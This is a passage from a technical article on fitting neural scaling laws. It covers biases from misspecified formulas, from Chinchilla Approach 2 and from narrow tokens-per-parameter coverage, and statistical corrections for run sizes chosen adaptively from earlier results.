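so that the loss falls from 2.7 at $x = 0$ towards a floor of 1.7. The lab doesn't know about the floor and fits a straight line to log loss, as in the running example. The table shows the results without any noise. They follow from the assumed law, not from a published study.

| Run sizes | Fitted slope of $\ln L$ | Predicted loss at $x = 8$ | True loss | Error |
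|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | $-0.102$ | 1.19 | 1.76 | 33% too low |
| 0, 1, 4 | $-0.079$ | 1.42 | 1.76 | 20% too low |

Both predictions are below 1.7, which no amount of compute could achieve. The line has a constant slope, while the true slope of $\ln L$ flattens from $-0.128$ per decade at $x = 0$ to $-0.012$ at $x = 8$. With $\sigma = 0.005$, the shorter ladder's error in log loss is $79\sigma$, compared with $12\sigma$ for the improving recipe and $0.78\sigma$ for choosing the third run's size from the early slope.

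The lab now chooses its next run from the early slope, jumping to $x = 4$ if the slope is steeper than the $-0.115$ it expects and going to $x = 2$ otherwise. The true slope between the first two runs is $-0.1145$, so the lab can't tell from those runs that the expected straight line is wrong. Without noise, the early slope is always slightly too flat for a jump, and the lab always predicts 1.19. With noise, it jumps a little less than half the time, and its predictions cluster around 1.19 and 1.42. Noise in the first two runs has almost no direct effect on the fitted line here, but it determines where the next run goes and therefore which line the lab fits. Switching between the clusters alone gives the predicted log loss a standard deviation of about $18\sigma$, nearly five times the total scatter under the same rule when the straight line was correct.

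Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, describe this effect as a conspiracy between nonlinearity and random explanatory variables. They split each observation into three parts,

$$y = (a + bx) + \eta(x) + \varepsilon,$$

where $a + bx$ is the best straight-line approximation, $\eta(x)$ is the gap between the true curve and that line, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Over the distribution of sampled $x$, the gap averages zero and is uncorrelated with $x$. These properties follow from the definition of the best line, so they hold however badly the line fits. If the distribution of $x$ changes, the best line changes too, and the estimated slope varies from sample to sample even without noise.

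Ordinary regression theory ignores the distribution of $x$, which *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) calls "perilous under misspecification". The theory of Buja and colleagues assumes that observations are independent draws, but a lab chooses its next run after seeing the last one. Their standard errors therefore can't be applied to such runs without further argument. The best line still depends on the sampled $x$, because that dependence is a property of least squares.

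*Models as Approximations — Part II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) defines a quantity estimated by regression as well specified if its value doesn't depend on where in the range the observations lie. In the example, the straight line's slope doesn't meet this definition, but a formula with a floor does, because without noise it recovers the true curve, and the loss of 1.76, from either set of three runs. A practical check based on this definition is to refit the formula to different parts of the data and see whether the answer changes.

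*Sequential, robust design strategies* (Wiens, 2002) splits the expected squared error of a prediction into variance and bias. For a given noise level, the variance depends only on where the observations lie, while the bias also depends on the gap between the true curve and the formula. Wiens's algorithm, an early example of one that chooses runs automatically, estimates this gap by smoothing the residuals, then places the next observation where it should reduce the total error most. Choosing runs from earlier results can therefore help correct a wrong formula. However, Wiens averages the error over the region where the experimenter can take observations. A scaling law's target lies outside that region, so there are no residuals near it to smooth.

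### Parabolas through runs of equal compute

The Chinchilla paper's Approach 2, a widely used method for finding the best split of a compute budget between parameters and training tokens, has an approximation of this kind built in. For each of several budgets $C$, researchers train models of different sizes $N$, setting the number of tokens $D$ so that $6ND = C$. They fit a parabola to the loss as a function of $\log N$ and take its minimum as the best size, $N^*$. They then fit a straight line to $\log N^*$ against $\log C$ and extend it to the large budget. The alternative, Approach 3, fits all five coefficients of the Chinchilla formula directly.

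Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, found that the method gives wrong answers even for noise-free data generated from the Chinchilla formula itself. To see why, write $w = \ln(N/N^*)$. At a fixed budget the formula becomes

$$L - E \;\propto\; \frac{e^{-\alpha w}}{\alpha} + \frac{e^{\beta w}}{\beta} = \text{constant} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\,w^2 + \frac{\beta^2-\alpha^2}{6}\,w^3 + \dots$$

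If $\alpha = \beta$, the cubic term vanishes and the curve is symmetric. Otherwise one arm is steeper than the other. A parabola has no cubic term, so least squares compensates by tilting it, which moves its minimum. For 15 sizes equally spaced on a log scale from $N^*/k$ to $kN^*$, the shift in $\ln N^*$ is about $0.114\,(\alpha-\beta)(\ln k)^2$ if only the terms shown are kept. Doubling the grid's width on the log scale therefore roughly quadruples the shift.

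The simulated errors in a companion article, Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, follow this pattern closely. The article fits simulated data at budgets from $10^{17}$ to $10^{21}$ FLOP, with every grid centred exactly on the true optimum, and predicts the best number of tokens at $10^{24}$ FLOP.

| Grid around the true optimum | Token error, Chinchilla exponents (0.34 and 0.28) | Token error, very unequal exponents (0.465 and 0.155) |
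|---|---|---|
| 1/2 to 2 times | $-0.3\%$ | $-1.7\%$ |
| 1/4 to 4 times | $-1.3\%$ | $-6.5\%$ |
| 1/8 to 8 times | $-2.9\%$ | $-13.9\%$ |
| 1/16 to 16 times | $-5.1\%$ | $-23.1\%$ |

The shift is the same at every budget, so it changes the level of the line for $N^*$ but not its slope. The relative error in the token count therefore stays constant however far the lab extrapolates.

Labs don't know the optimum beforehand, so their grids are rarely centred on it. An off-centre grid causes an error even when $\alpha = \beta$, because it contains more of one arm of the curve than the other. This error is largest for narrow grids. If the centre is at three times the best token count, a grid from half to twice the centre doesn't contain the optimum, and the lab has to extrapolate the parabola to find it. With the wider grid, from an eighth to eight times the centre, the predicted token count was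 only 2.6% too high. Widening the grid reduces the error from a misplaced centre but increases the error from unequal exponents.

A centre that drifts as the budget grows is more serious, because the error then differs between budgets and changes the slope of the line for $N^*$. The prediction gets worse the further it extrapolates. Czech and colleagues simulated a centre that was correct at the smallest budget and three times too high at the largest. For the very unequal exponents, the predicted token count at $10^{24}$ FLOP was off by up to 35%.

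A lab could easily create such a drift by using an early estimate of the best ratio to place all its later grids. Updating the centre after each budget should usually help. In the noise-free simulation, a threefold error in the centre led to a 2.6% error in the estimated optimum, so a lab that centred its next grid on the latest estimate would be much closer to the true optimum. Narrowing the grid around an early guess before the data have confirmed it is also risky.

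### Six real experiments and a replacement method

Czech and colleagues also examined six real experiments: the Chinchilla runs as reconstructed by Epoch AI, the runs for Meta's Llama 3, three experiments from the Marin project, and one from the *(Mis)Fitting* survey. In the published curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek's models, they saw grids that were off-centre at some budgets, by amounts that appeared to vary with the budget. They don't establish why, or trace how any of the six experiments chose its grid centres, though they describe such centres in general as guesses informed by prior estimates or heuristics. The curves therefore show that misplaced grids occur in prominent studies, but not that feedback from earlier results caused the misplacement.

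The clearest estimate of the consequences comes from Llama 3. Czech and colleagues read the data points off the published figure and extrapolated to the $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP that Meta used for its largest model. Approach 2 gave a token count about 60% higher than Approach 3, with a correspondingly smaller model. They estimated that the better split between model size and tokens would reach the same loss with 6.5% less compute, saving about \$1.4 million (90% interval \$0.4 million to \$2.9 million). Such a large error in the token count wastes relatively little compute because the loss changes slowly near the optimum.

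The 6.5% is a disagreement between two methods, since nobody knows the true optimum at that scale. It is an error in Approach 2 only if the Chinchilla formula is right, which the researchers list as an assumption. The simulated biases don't explain it either. Llama 3's exponents are nearly equal, and only 0.2% of the budget was wasted in a simulation with a narrow grid and a threefold drift.

Czech and colleagues nearly eliminated the gap by filtering the Llama 3 data, mainly by removing off-centre points and budgets at which the parabola had too little curvature. For the Chinchilla data, the same filters reduced the estimated waste from 37.9% to 12.5%. These exclusions depend partly on the measured losses, so they carry the risks of discarding runs that miss the trend. The agreement after filtering identifies the runs that caused the disagreement without establishing which method was closer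 to the truth.

Their proposed replacement is called VPNLS, short for Variable Projection with Non-negative Least Squares. Once $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed, the Chinchilla formula is linear in the other three coefficients:

$$L = E\cdot 1 + A\cdot N^{-\alpha} + B\cdot D^{-\beta}.$$

With the exponents fixed, least squares can find the best non-negative $E$, $A$ and $B$ directly. The computer tries many pairs of exponents, typically on a 32-by-32 grid, solves for the other coefficients each time and refines the best pair with a standard optimiser. This avoids the error from approximating the curve by a parabola. It also makes the search much easier. The condition number compares how sharply the sum of squares rises in its steepest and flattest directions, and when it is large, very different coefficients fit almost equally well. In one simulated example, the condition number fell from $3.5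 \times 10^{11}$ to 11.

Czech and colleagues compared the methods on 9,216 noisy simulated datasets with very unequal exponents and drifting grids. The worst error in the exponent for $N^*$ was 716% with Approach 2, 44% with Approach 3 as published in the Chinchilla paper, and 34% with VPNLS. VPNLS and Approach 3 were typically about equally accurate, so VPNLS is mainly a more reliable way to compute the same kind of fit. It still depends on the Chinchilla formula and, like any fitting method, can't supply information that the runs don't contain.

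### One ratio of tokens to parameters

Missing information is a particular problem when every run uses the same number of training tokens per parameter. Once early results favour a ratio, training all later runs at that ratio seems efficient because each run then makes nearly the best use of its compute. Many studies have done this with the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

Setting $D = kN$ turns the Chinchilla formula into

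$$L = E + A N^{-\alpha} + B k^{-\beta} N^{-\beta}.$$

Both scale terms now depend only on $N$. If $\alpha = \beta$, they merge into a single term, $(A + Bk^{-\alpha})N^{-\alpha}$, and no number of runs can separate $A$ from $B$. With the Chinchilla exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, the terms differ by a factor proportional to $N^{0.06}$. This factor grows by only 18% when the model becomes 15 times larger, so the terms are very hard to tell apart.

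*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* proves that the condition number for $A$ and $B$ then grows as $1/(\alpha-\beta)^2$, so halving the difference between the exponents quadruples it. It was between 1,000 and 10,000 for the study's 14 model sizes, which span a factor of about 15. If the other coefficients are known, the worst-determined combination of $A$ and $B$ is therefore roughly 30 to 100 times as uncertain as the best-determined one, because this ratio is the square root of the condition number.

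A lab can still predict the loss of a larger model at the same ratio, because that prediction needs only the well-determined combination. But if the lab uses the fitted law to compare ratios, for example to judge whether a smaller model trained on more text would do better, it will get a definite answer that the data hardly constrain.

The study tested this with about 1,900 small models of 5 to 77 million parameters, trained on five text collections. One design used twelve fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other crossed ten model sizes with twelve dataset sizes, so the ratio varied much more widely. On models held out from both fits, the typical error in loss was 0.237 with the fixed ratios and 0.156 with the crossed grid. The fixed-ratio design matched the runs used for fitting more closely, with an average $R^2$ of 0.985 against 0.953, so close agreement with those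 runs was a poor guide to the quality of the predictions.

The crossed grid had the smaller error in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons. The comparisons reuse the same training runs, so they are not independent. Many of the held-out models were also far from the fixed ratios, where the crossed grid should do well. For held-out models near the fixed ratios, it had the smaller error in 72.1% of comparisons.

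Wider designs did less well in other tests. In comparisons between equal numbers of runs below the study's threshold for adequate spread, they won 68.5% of the time for the Chinchilla formula, but only about half the time on the two specialised text collections. In ten public sets of training results, including models with a billion or more parameters, they won 50% of comparisons at the study's standard threshold. Mathematically, a single ratio can't determine the split between parameters and data well, but the evidence that wider coverage improves predictions comes mainly from very small models.

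The choice of runs can still change the recommended allocation a lot. On Wikipedia text, the fixed-ratio design implied that the best model size grows as $C^{0.36}$, while the crossed grid gave $C^{0.68}$. Across five orders of magnitude in compute, the recommended model sizes would diverge by a factor of about 40. This comparison doesn't establish which exponent is right. The crossed grid's exponent isn't trustworthy either, because its fit put the irreducible loss at zero, the lowest value allowed.

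The study also gives a rough test that a lab can apply before training anything. With equal numbers of runs at each ratio $k$ and a maximum acceptable condition number $\kappa$, the ratios are spread widely enough if

$$\mathrm{Var}(k^{-\beta}) \;\ge\; \frac{\left(1 + \mathrm{mean}(k^{-2\beta})\right)^2}{\kappa}.$$

For $\beta = 0.28$ and $\kappa = 100$, ratios of 20 and 400 pass the test because their variance of 0.0151 exceeds the threshold of 0.0123. Ratios of 20 and 100 fail because their variance is 0.0061 and the threshold is 0.0128. The test is approximate, however. For the study's ten training sizes, the exact condition number with ratios of 20 and 100 is 80, which would be acceptable. Of the 24 published designs the study checked, 11 passed. The original Chinchilla design passed comfortably because it covered a wide range of ratios.

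### Checks on a finished ladder

The easiest first check is to plot the residuals against scale. If the fit is a straight line but the loss has a floor, the smallest and largest runs lie above the line and the middle ones below. With the assumed law and runs at 0, 1 and 2, the residuals are $+0.004$, $-0.008$ and $+0.004$. This bend is only 2.0 standard deviations from zero when $\sigma = 0.005$, so noise can easily hide it. For runs at 0, 1 and 4, it is 5.2 standard deviations from zero. In both cases the lab needs repeated seeds to know $\sigma$, because fitting two coefficients to three runs leaves too little information to estimate it. The lab should also plot the residuals against tokens per parameter, since a curve can fit well across scale but badly across ratios.

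Residuals that show no bend support the formula only if the recipe stayed the same across runs. Suppose a better recipe lowers the log loss of the third run, at $x = 2$, by 0.025. This almost exactly cancels the bend caused by the floor, so the three points lie almost on a line with a slope of $-0.1145$, which predicts a loss of 1.08 at the target. The confounding from the recipe change has hidden the misspecification, so the fit looks better even though its prediction is worse.

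Refitting without the smallest or largest runs shows how the same problem affects the prediction. In the three-run ladder, the full fit predicts 1.19. Leaving out the largest run gives 1.08, and leaving out the smallest gives 1.28. The prediction rises as the remaining runs get closer to the target, as expected if the line ignores a floor. With so few runs, refitting provides exactly the same evidence as the residuals, so the two refits again differ by 2.0 standard deviations. In a longer ladder, the lab can drop one size after another and look for a steady trend. It should report all the refits, because reporting only the best-looking one would be another form of selection.

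Comparing the predictions of different formulas at the target can reveal a difference that doesn't show near the data. A formula with a floor, fitted to runs at 0, 1 and 2, predicts 1.76, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.17 due to noise. The straight line fitted to the same runs predicts 1.19, with a standard deviation of only 0.03. A lab that chose the prediction with the smaller standard deviation would choose the wrong one. The difference of 0.57 between the predictions is a better indication of the lab's uncertainty, although formulas can also give similar predictions because they are wrong in the same way.

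Held-out runs can help choose between formulas. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) fitted several formulas to the same data and tested them on the roughly 10% of runs with the most compute. On the original Chinchilla data, typical errors in log loss were 0.023 for the Chinchilla formula, 0.019 for an extension that allows for repeated data, and 0.067 for a third formula that depends only on the amount of data. Bryant and Liu's own formula, which adds a term for overfitting and an upper limit on the loss, had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests, nine of which held out the runs with the most data instead. This is good evidence for short extrapolations, but the tenth of existing runs with the most compute is usually far closer in scale to the rest than a frontier model would be.

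The most informative check is to write down a prediction and then do a new run away from the region the lab currently favours. The line through runs at 0, 1 and 2 predicts a loss of 1.79 at $x = 4$, whereas the true law gives 1.95. The gap is about seven standard deviations, so a single run would reveal the error. If the lab then fits a formula with a floor to the runs at 0, 1 and 4, the standard deviation at the target is about 0.04, compared with 0.17 for the shorter ladder.

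A run at $x = 4$ takes 100 times as much compute as one at $x = 2$, so this check isn't always practical. Testing another ratio of tokens to parameters can take much less compute. A lab that has settled on 20 tokens per parameter can try 400 at the same compute by training a model 4.5 times smaller on 4.5 times as many tokens. It should decide on a few such runs before the early results favour one region, and include them in the fit whatever their losses are.

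## Computing corrected estimates and intervals

If the formula is right and every run used the same recipe, the remaining errors come from noise and from decisions that depended on that noise. A lab that knows how it made those decisions can try to correct for them, although statisticians disagree about whether it should.

### The likelihood of an adaptive ladder

The likelihood is the probability of the observed data, regarded as a function of the unknown coefficients, here $\theta = (a, b)$. A lab picks a size $x_i$ and then observes a log loss $y_i$, so the likelihood of the whole ladder is

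$$\prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, y_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, y_{i-1}) \;\times\; \prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta).$$

The first product contains the selection terms and the second contains the result terms. If the lab chose each size from results it recorded, perhaps partly at random, the selection terms don't contain $\theta$. In the running example, the lab jumps to $x = 4$ if the early slope is steeper than $-0.115$ and otherwise goes to $x = 2$. Given the first two results, the selection term for the third run is 1 for the size this rule prescribes and 0 for the other, whatever the true law is. The selection term therefore drops out, leaving the same likelihood as for a ladder that the lab fixed in advance. With normal noise, least squares maximises that likelihood in both cases.

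A Bayesian analysis multiplies the likelihood by a prior distribution for $\theta$ and rescales the result to get the posterior distribution. The posterior, like the likelihood, is therefore the same as if the lab had fixed the runs in advance. With a flat prior and a known $\sigma$, the posterior for the log loss at $x = 8$ is normal and centred on the least-squares prediction. Its standard deviation is $2.2\sigma$ if the third run was at $x = 4$ and $5.0\sigma$ if it was at $x = 2$. The posterior does not correct for the bias from this rule, which makes predictions too high by $0.78\sigma$ on average.

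The two calculations don't contradict each other, because they average over different things. A Bayesian wants to know what these three results imply about the law, and considers ladders that the lab could have trained but didn't to be irrelevant. What the lab would have done after different results does matter to a frequentist, who wants to know how the procedure performs when labs use it repeatedly on the same law. If true slopes vary as the prior describes, the errors of the posterior mean average zero, even among only those ladders that took the short step, but they generally don't average zero at one particular true slope. Much of the practical disagreement is therefore about whether the prior is believable, and a flat prior on a scaling exponent is hard to defend when earlier work has narrowed the exponent to a small range.

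The selection terms no longer drop out if the lab chose runs using information it didn't record. For example, if it picked the third size after looking at an unreported ladder with the same recipe, the choice carries information about $\theta$.

Discarded results cause a similar problem. If the lab trains $k$ runs with identical settings and records only the lowest log loss $y$, the result term has to be the density of the lowest of $k$ draws,

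$$\frac{k}{\sigma}\,\phi(z)\,[1 - \Phi(z)]^{k-1}, \qquad z = \frac{y - m}{\sigma},$$

where $m$ is the true mean. For $k = 16$, this is largest when $m$ lies $1.64\sigma$ above the recorded value, which is close to the average luck of $1.77\sigma$. A lab that recorded all 16 losses needs no such adjustment, because the ordinary likelihood of all 16 already gives the right answer.

The two views differ most visibly on early stopping. Weng and Coad note in *Bias approximations for likelihood-based estimators* that a stopping rule leaves the form of the likelihood unchanged but can affect the estimate's sampling distribution in a complicated way. In the earlier example, ladders that stopped after a disappointing second run predicted a log loss $8.5\sigma$ too high on average. A Bayesian with a flat prior would make no correction, but would report a posterior standard deviation of $10.6\sigma$,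 which is larger than the average error.

### The case for ordinary intervals

Ford and Silvey took a practical approach in 1980 and simulated an adaptive experiment to see whether the usual intervals worked. Their model was a parabola,

$$y = \theta_1 u + \theta_2 u^2 + \varepsilon, \qquad -1 \le u \le 1,$$

and they wanted its turning point, $g = -\theta_1/(2\theta_2)$. Approach 2 estimates the same kind of quantity when it takes the minimum of a parabola as the best model size. After one observation at each end of the range, Ford and Silvey always placed the next one where it would add most to the information about $g$, judging by the current estimates. This rule only ever picks $u = -1$ or $u = 1$, so earlier results affect only how often it returns to each end. They then computed 95% intervals as if they had fixed all the points beforehand, and these contained the true value in close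 to 95% of the simulations.

Wu (1985), in *Asymptotic Inference from Sequential Design in a Nonlinear Situation*, explained why. As observations accumulate, the share at $u = -1$ settles at

$$\frac{|\theta_1 + \theta_2|}{|\theta_1 + \theta_2| + |\theta_2 - \theta_1|},$$

which is the best share for someone who already knows the coefficients. Early luck then has almost no influence on the final design, and the usual normal approximation holds. Wu extended the argument to linear models in general, under conditions on how the information grows.

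His proof is for large samples, and a scaling-law ladder is small. For small samples he refers to a separate manuscript with Ford and Titterington. The three-run example is simple enough to check directly, though. If $\sigma$ is known and the lab's threshold equals the true slope, the ordinary interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the prediction covers the truth in exactly 95% of ladders, despite the bias. This is because reversing the sign of all the noise turns steep early slopes into flat ones, while for a fixed set of sizes every miss remains a miss in the other direction. The chance of a miss is therefore the same after a steep start as after a flat one, and since the two average 5%, each must be 5%. For other thresholds, coverage stays within about half a percentage point of 95%.

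The bias appears when one looks at the direction of the misses.

| Ladders | True log loss below the interval | True log loss above the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third run at $x = 2$ | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Third run at $x = 4$ | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| All | 3.0% | 2.0% |

A lab that only wants a two-sided interval can use the ordinary one here, but a lab deciding whether to fund a large run may care mainly about the risk that the loss falls above the interval. After a jump to $x = 4$, that risk is 3.5%, not the 2.5% the lab would assume.

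These calculations assume that the lab knows $\sigma$ from repeated seeds. If it has to estimate $\sigma$ from the one residual degree of freedom in a three-run fit, the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 1.96 to 12.7, and the interval is too wide to be useful with or without feedback.

### Lai and Wei's conditions

Most later work starts from results that Lai and Wei published in 1982 for linear regressions in which each setting may depend on earlier results. Khamaru, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Optimal Inference in Adaptive Linear Regression*, summarise them. Let $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $X'X$, which measure the information about the worst- and best-determined combinations of coefficients. Least squares converges to the truth if

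$$\lambda_{\min} \to \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\log \lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}} \to 0.$$

These conditions are mild, but a lab could violate them. Suppose it trains one run at $x = 0$, one at $x = 1$, and every later run at $x = 4$. With enough runs, it can estimate the loss at $x = 4$ as precisely as it likes. However, the later runs measure only the loss at that point, so the slope estimate still depends on the first two runs. As a result, the smallest eigenvalue never exceeds about 1.5, and the slope's standard deviation never falls below $0.2\sigma$ per decade.

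Normal intervals require a further condition called stability. There must be a sequence of matrices $B_n$, fixed in advance, such that

$$B_n^{-1} X'X \to I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Someone who knew the true law and the lab's rule could then predict, before any training, roughly how much information the finished experiment would contain. In Ford and Silvey's example this generally holds because the share of observations at each end settles down.

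Khamaru and colleagues show that normality can fail under a bandit rule that picks the option with the better average 90% of the time and a random option otherwise. They ran 5,000 simulations of 1,000 observations each, with a true mean of 0.3 for both options. Because the means are equal, chance determines which option gets most of the observations. The amount of information about either option therefore has a two-peaked distribution, and the option's estimated mean isn't normally distributed even after rescaling. Lai and Wei's own counterexample was a time series in which each value equals the previous one plus fresh noise.

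A ladder would fail in the same way if the lab used the early slope once to decide whether to put all its remaining runs at large or small sizes, and that slope was right at the decision threshold. Stability is a property of infinitely long experiments, so nobody can verify it from ten runs. A useful substitute is to consider whether different seeds would have led to similar run sizes. If every decision was clear-cut, the ordinary interval is probably adequate.

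### Subtracting an approximate bias

*Approximate bias calculations for sequentially designed experiments* (1998), by Coad and Woodroofe, derives approximations for the bias and variance of estimates in adaptive linear models, including ones with a stopping rule. Ford and Silvey's design was among the cases used to check them. Weng and Coad later found a more general version. For a linear model with a set number of runs, their formula for the bias of coefficient $i$ is

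$$E[\hat\theta_i] - \theta_i \approx \frac1n \sum_j \frac{\partial M_{ij}}{\partial \theta_j},$$

where $M$ is the limit of $n\sigma^2 (X'X)^{-1}$. If the lab would choose the same sizes whatever the true law, $M$ doesn't change with $\theta$, all the derivatives are zero and there is no bias. Otherwise the bias depends on how quickly the design shifts as the true coefficients shift. To apply the correction, the lab works out $M$ from its rule, puts in the estimated coefficients and subtracts the result.

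One of Weng and Coad's simulations estimated a mean from unit-variance normal data and stopped once the running total reached 50 or −50. With a true mean of 1, the estimate averaged 1.019 over 10,000 repetitions. The formula gives a bias of $1/50$, and subtracting it lowered the average to 0.999 and left the variance at 0.020. In a time series with a coefficient of 0.8 and 50 observations, the correction raised the average estimate from 0.761 to 0.786 and the variance from 0.008 to 0.009.

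They also tried a variant due to Whitehead, which solves $\hat\theta = \tilde\theta + b(\tilde\theta)$ for the value $\tilde\theta$ that, plus its own bias $b(\tilde\theta)$, equals the observed estimate $\hat\theta$. If the bias is upward and proportional to the true value, this divides the estimate by a number greater than 1, which also reduces its variance.

The approximation requires the design to change smoothly with the coefficients. It works for a rule such as going half a decade further for every 0.01 of extra slope, but not for a hard threshold, where $M$ is constant on either side and jumps at the threshold. The derivative is then zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it doesn't exist and where the ladder's bias is largest.

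### Estimators that don't need the exact rule

Deshpande, Mackey and colleagues (2018), in *Accurate Inference in Adaptive Linear Models*, proposed a correction called W-decorrelation for analysts who know little about how the experimenters made their choices. It adds a weighted sum of the residuals to the least-squares estimate:

$$\hat\theta^{\,d} = \hat\theta + W(y - X\hat\theta).$$

Substituting $y = X\theta + \varepsilon$ splits the error into two parts,

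$$\hat\theta^{\,d} - \theta = (I - WX)(\hat\theta - \theta) + W\varepsilon.$$

The analyst computes the columns of $W$ one at a time, in the order of the runs. Column $i$ uses only the sizes up to and including run $i$, so it can't depend on that run's noise, and $W\varepsilon$ averages exactly zero. Each column also makes $I - WX$ as small as possible, subject to a penalty on large weights:

$$w_i = \frac{(I - W_{i-1}X_{i-1})\,x_i}{\lambda + \lVert x_i \rVert^2},$$

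where $x_i$ is now the whole row for run $i$, such as $(1, 4)$, and $W_{i-1}$ and $X_{i-1}$ cover the earlier runs. A small $\lambda$ removes more bias and adds more variance. Deshpande and colleagues recommend setting it below the values that $\lambda_{\min}$ is likely to take, so the analyst needs only a rough idea of how widely the experiment explored. In their simulations they used the 10th percentile of $\lambda_{\min}$.

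The method was tested on simulated trials with 444 patients and two treatments with mean outcomes of 0.30 and 0.31. Each trial was repeated 4,000 times under three allocation rules. Ordinary one-sided intervals contained the true value too often on one side and too rarely on the other, as in the ladder. The corrected intervals were wider and had close to the intended coverage, except in a few cases under one of the rules.

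The method achieves very little on the three-run ladder. With $\lambda = 0.8$, just below the smallest eigenvalue of the short ladder, the bias in the prediction at $x = 8$ falls only from $0.78\sigma$ to $0.66\sigma$, while the root-mean-square error, which combines bias and scatter, rises from $3.86\sigma$ to $4.25\sigma$. Three runs are too few for the weights to bring $I - WX$ close to zero, so most of the original error remains.

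Khamaru and colleagues refined the idea as online debiasing. W-decorrelation uses the same $\lambda$ for every combination of coefficients, even though an experiment usually provides far more information about some than about others. Their version replaces $\lambda$ with a sequence of matrices that depend on the information gathered so far, which gives more precise estimates where there are more data. The analyst still doesn't need to know the rule for choosing runs. The matrices must meet several technical conditions, all of which concern large samples.

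They also proved a limit on what any correction can do. The ratio of a single coefficient's mean squared error to the variance that least-squares theory assigns to it is $1$ when sizes are fixed in advance. Under the worst adaptive rule, this ratio is at least a constant times $d \log n$ for any estimator, where $d$ is the number of coefficients and the noise has unit variance. Lin, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Limits of Adaptive Linear Models*, found that the penalty grows with $k$ instead of $d$, up to logarithmic factors, if the experimenters choose only $k$ of the variables from earlier results and the rest vary independently. A scaling law doesn't fit this case neatly, because even if a lab chooses only the model size adaptively, model size affects the columns for both $A$ and $\alpha$ in the Chinchilla formula's linear approximation.

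Ying, Khamaru and Zhang (2023), in *Adaptive Linear Estimating Equations*, start from a different equation. Least squares solves $\sum_t x_t(y_t - x_t'\hat\theta) = 0$. They solve

$$\sum_t w_t\,(y_t - x_t'\hat\theta) = 0,$$

with weights $w_t$ that depend only on the data before result $t$ and on the current setting. For a bandit, the weight is roughly $x_t$ divided by the square root of the information collected so far about that option, with some logarithmic factors. The squared weights then add up to nearly the same total however the experimenters distributed the observations. In effect, the weights are stable even when the design isn't, and a normal interval follows. The region it gives is always larger than the one from least squares, so analysts pay for the protection even when they didn't need it.

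One of their simulations, repeated 1,000 times, had 20 coefficients and a rule that chose mostly by current estimates. The table shows results for regions with nominal 80% coverage. The last column gives the average width per coefficient relative to least squares, computed as the 20th root of the ratio of typical volumes.

| Method | Coverage | Relative width per coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 77.6% | 1.0 |
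| Adaptive estimating equations | 80.5% | 1.5 |
| W-decorrelation | 77.7% | 4.0 |
| Concentration bound | 100.0% | 2.6 |

The concentration bound gives an interval that holds under any selection rule and for any number of observations, provided extreme noise is rare enough. In this simulation, its intervals were so wide that they always contained the true value. The least-squares intervals fell short of their nominal coverage by less than two standard errors of the simulated coverage. Ying and colleagues found clearer undercoverage in a two-option bandit with equal means, where stability fails.

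None of these tests involves a scaling law. Deshpande and colleagues and Ying and colleagues both used bandits and time series, Khamaru and colleagues added active learning, and Weng and Coad used standard statistical models. The theory for the estimators in this group also covers linear models with many observations, while a typical ladder has a few dozen runs at most and is often fitted with a nonlinear formula.

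### Conditioning on the decisions

If the lab knows its rule exactly, it can use the conditional likelihood, which Nie and colleagues proposed for adaptive experiments. It is the probability of the results given that the lab made the decisions it did. For a ladder that jumped to $x = 4$, the early slope must have been steeper than $-0.115$. If the true slope is $b$, this happens with probability $\Phi\big((-0.115 - b)/(\sqrt2\,\sigma)\big)$, so the quantity to maximise is

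$$\ln L(a, b) - \ln \Phi\!\left(\frac{-0.115 - b}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $L$ is the ordinary likelihood. The second term favours flatter slopes, for which the observed jump would have been more of a coincidence. When the fitted slope is close to the threshold, it flattens the estimate by about $0.065\sigma$ per decade, which cancels the average error of ladders that jumped.

With many decisions, the probability of the whole sequence becomes hard to calculate, and hard thresholds make the function difficult to maximise. Nie and colleagues therefore add random noise to each decision while collecting the data, so their method can't correct a finished experiment. In simulations with two options and 16 observations, it left 1.6% to 8.3% of the original bias and reduced the mean squared error to 40–52% of its original value. With five options and 20 observations, 9% to 18% of the bias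 remained, and the mean squared error was still 89% to 99% of the original. Removing the bias can't explain all of the reduction in error with two options. Part of it probably comes from the added randomness, which spreads the observations more evenly.

They compared this with data splitting, which uses one set of observations to guide the decisions and a separate set to compute the estimates. Splitting removes the bias completely for any rule, but in these short experiments its mean squared error was 1% to 35% higher than with no correction, because the estimates used only half the data. Weighting each observation by the inverse of its selection probability gave a mean squared error 2.4 to 4 times as large as with no correction.

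Splitting is more attractive for a ladder because the small runs guide the decisions. The lab could train a second seed at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, use the first pair to choose the size of the third run, and fit the line to the second pair and the third run. The prediction is then exactly unbiased, and its root-mean-square error is $3.86\sigma$, the same as without splitting. The two extra runs use at most 11% as much compute as the third run.

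### An interval for any choice of sizes

A lab that no longer remembers its rule can still get a guaranteed interval. The prediction error is $\sum_i w_i\varepsilon_i$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

$$\Big|\sum_i w_i \varepsilon_i\Big| \le \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i \varepsilon_i^2}.$$

The first root, multiplied by $\sigma$, is the ordinary standard error. The rule can influence it, but the lab can calculate it from the sizes it actually used. The second root doesn't depend on the sizes. With three runs and normal noise, it stays below $2.80\sigma$ in 95% of repetitions. An interval of 2.80 standard errors on either side therefore has at least 95% coverage for any rule that chooses sizes from earlier results. After a jump to $x = 4$, its half-width is $6.2\sigma$, compared with $4.4\sigma$ for the ordinary 95% interval.

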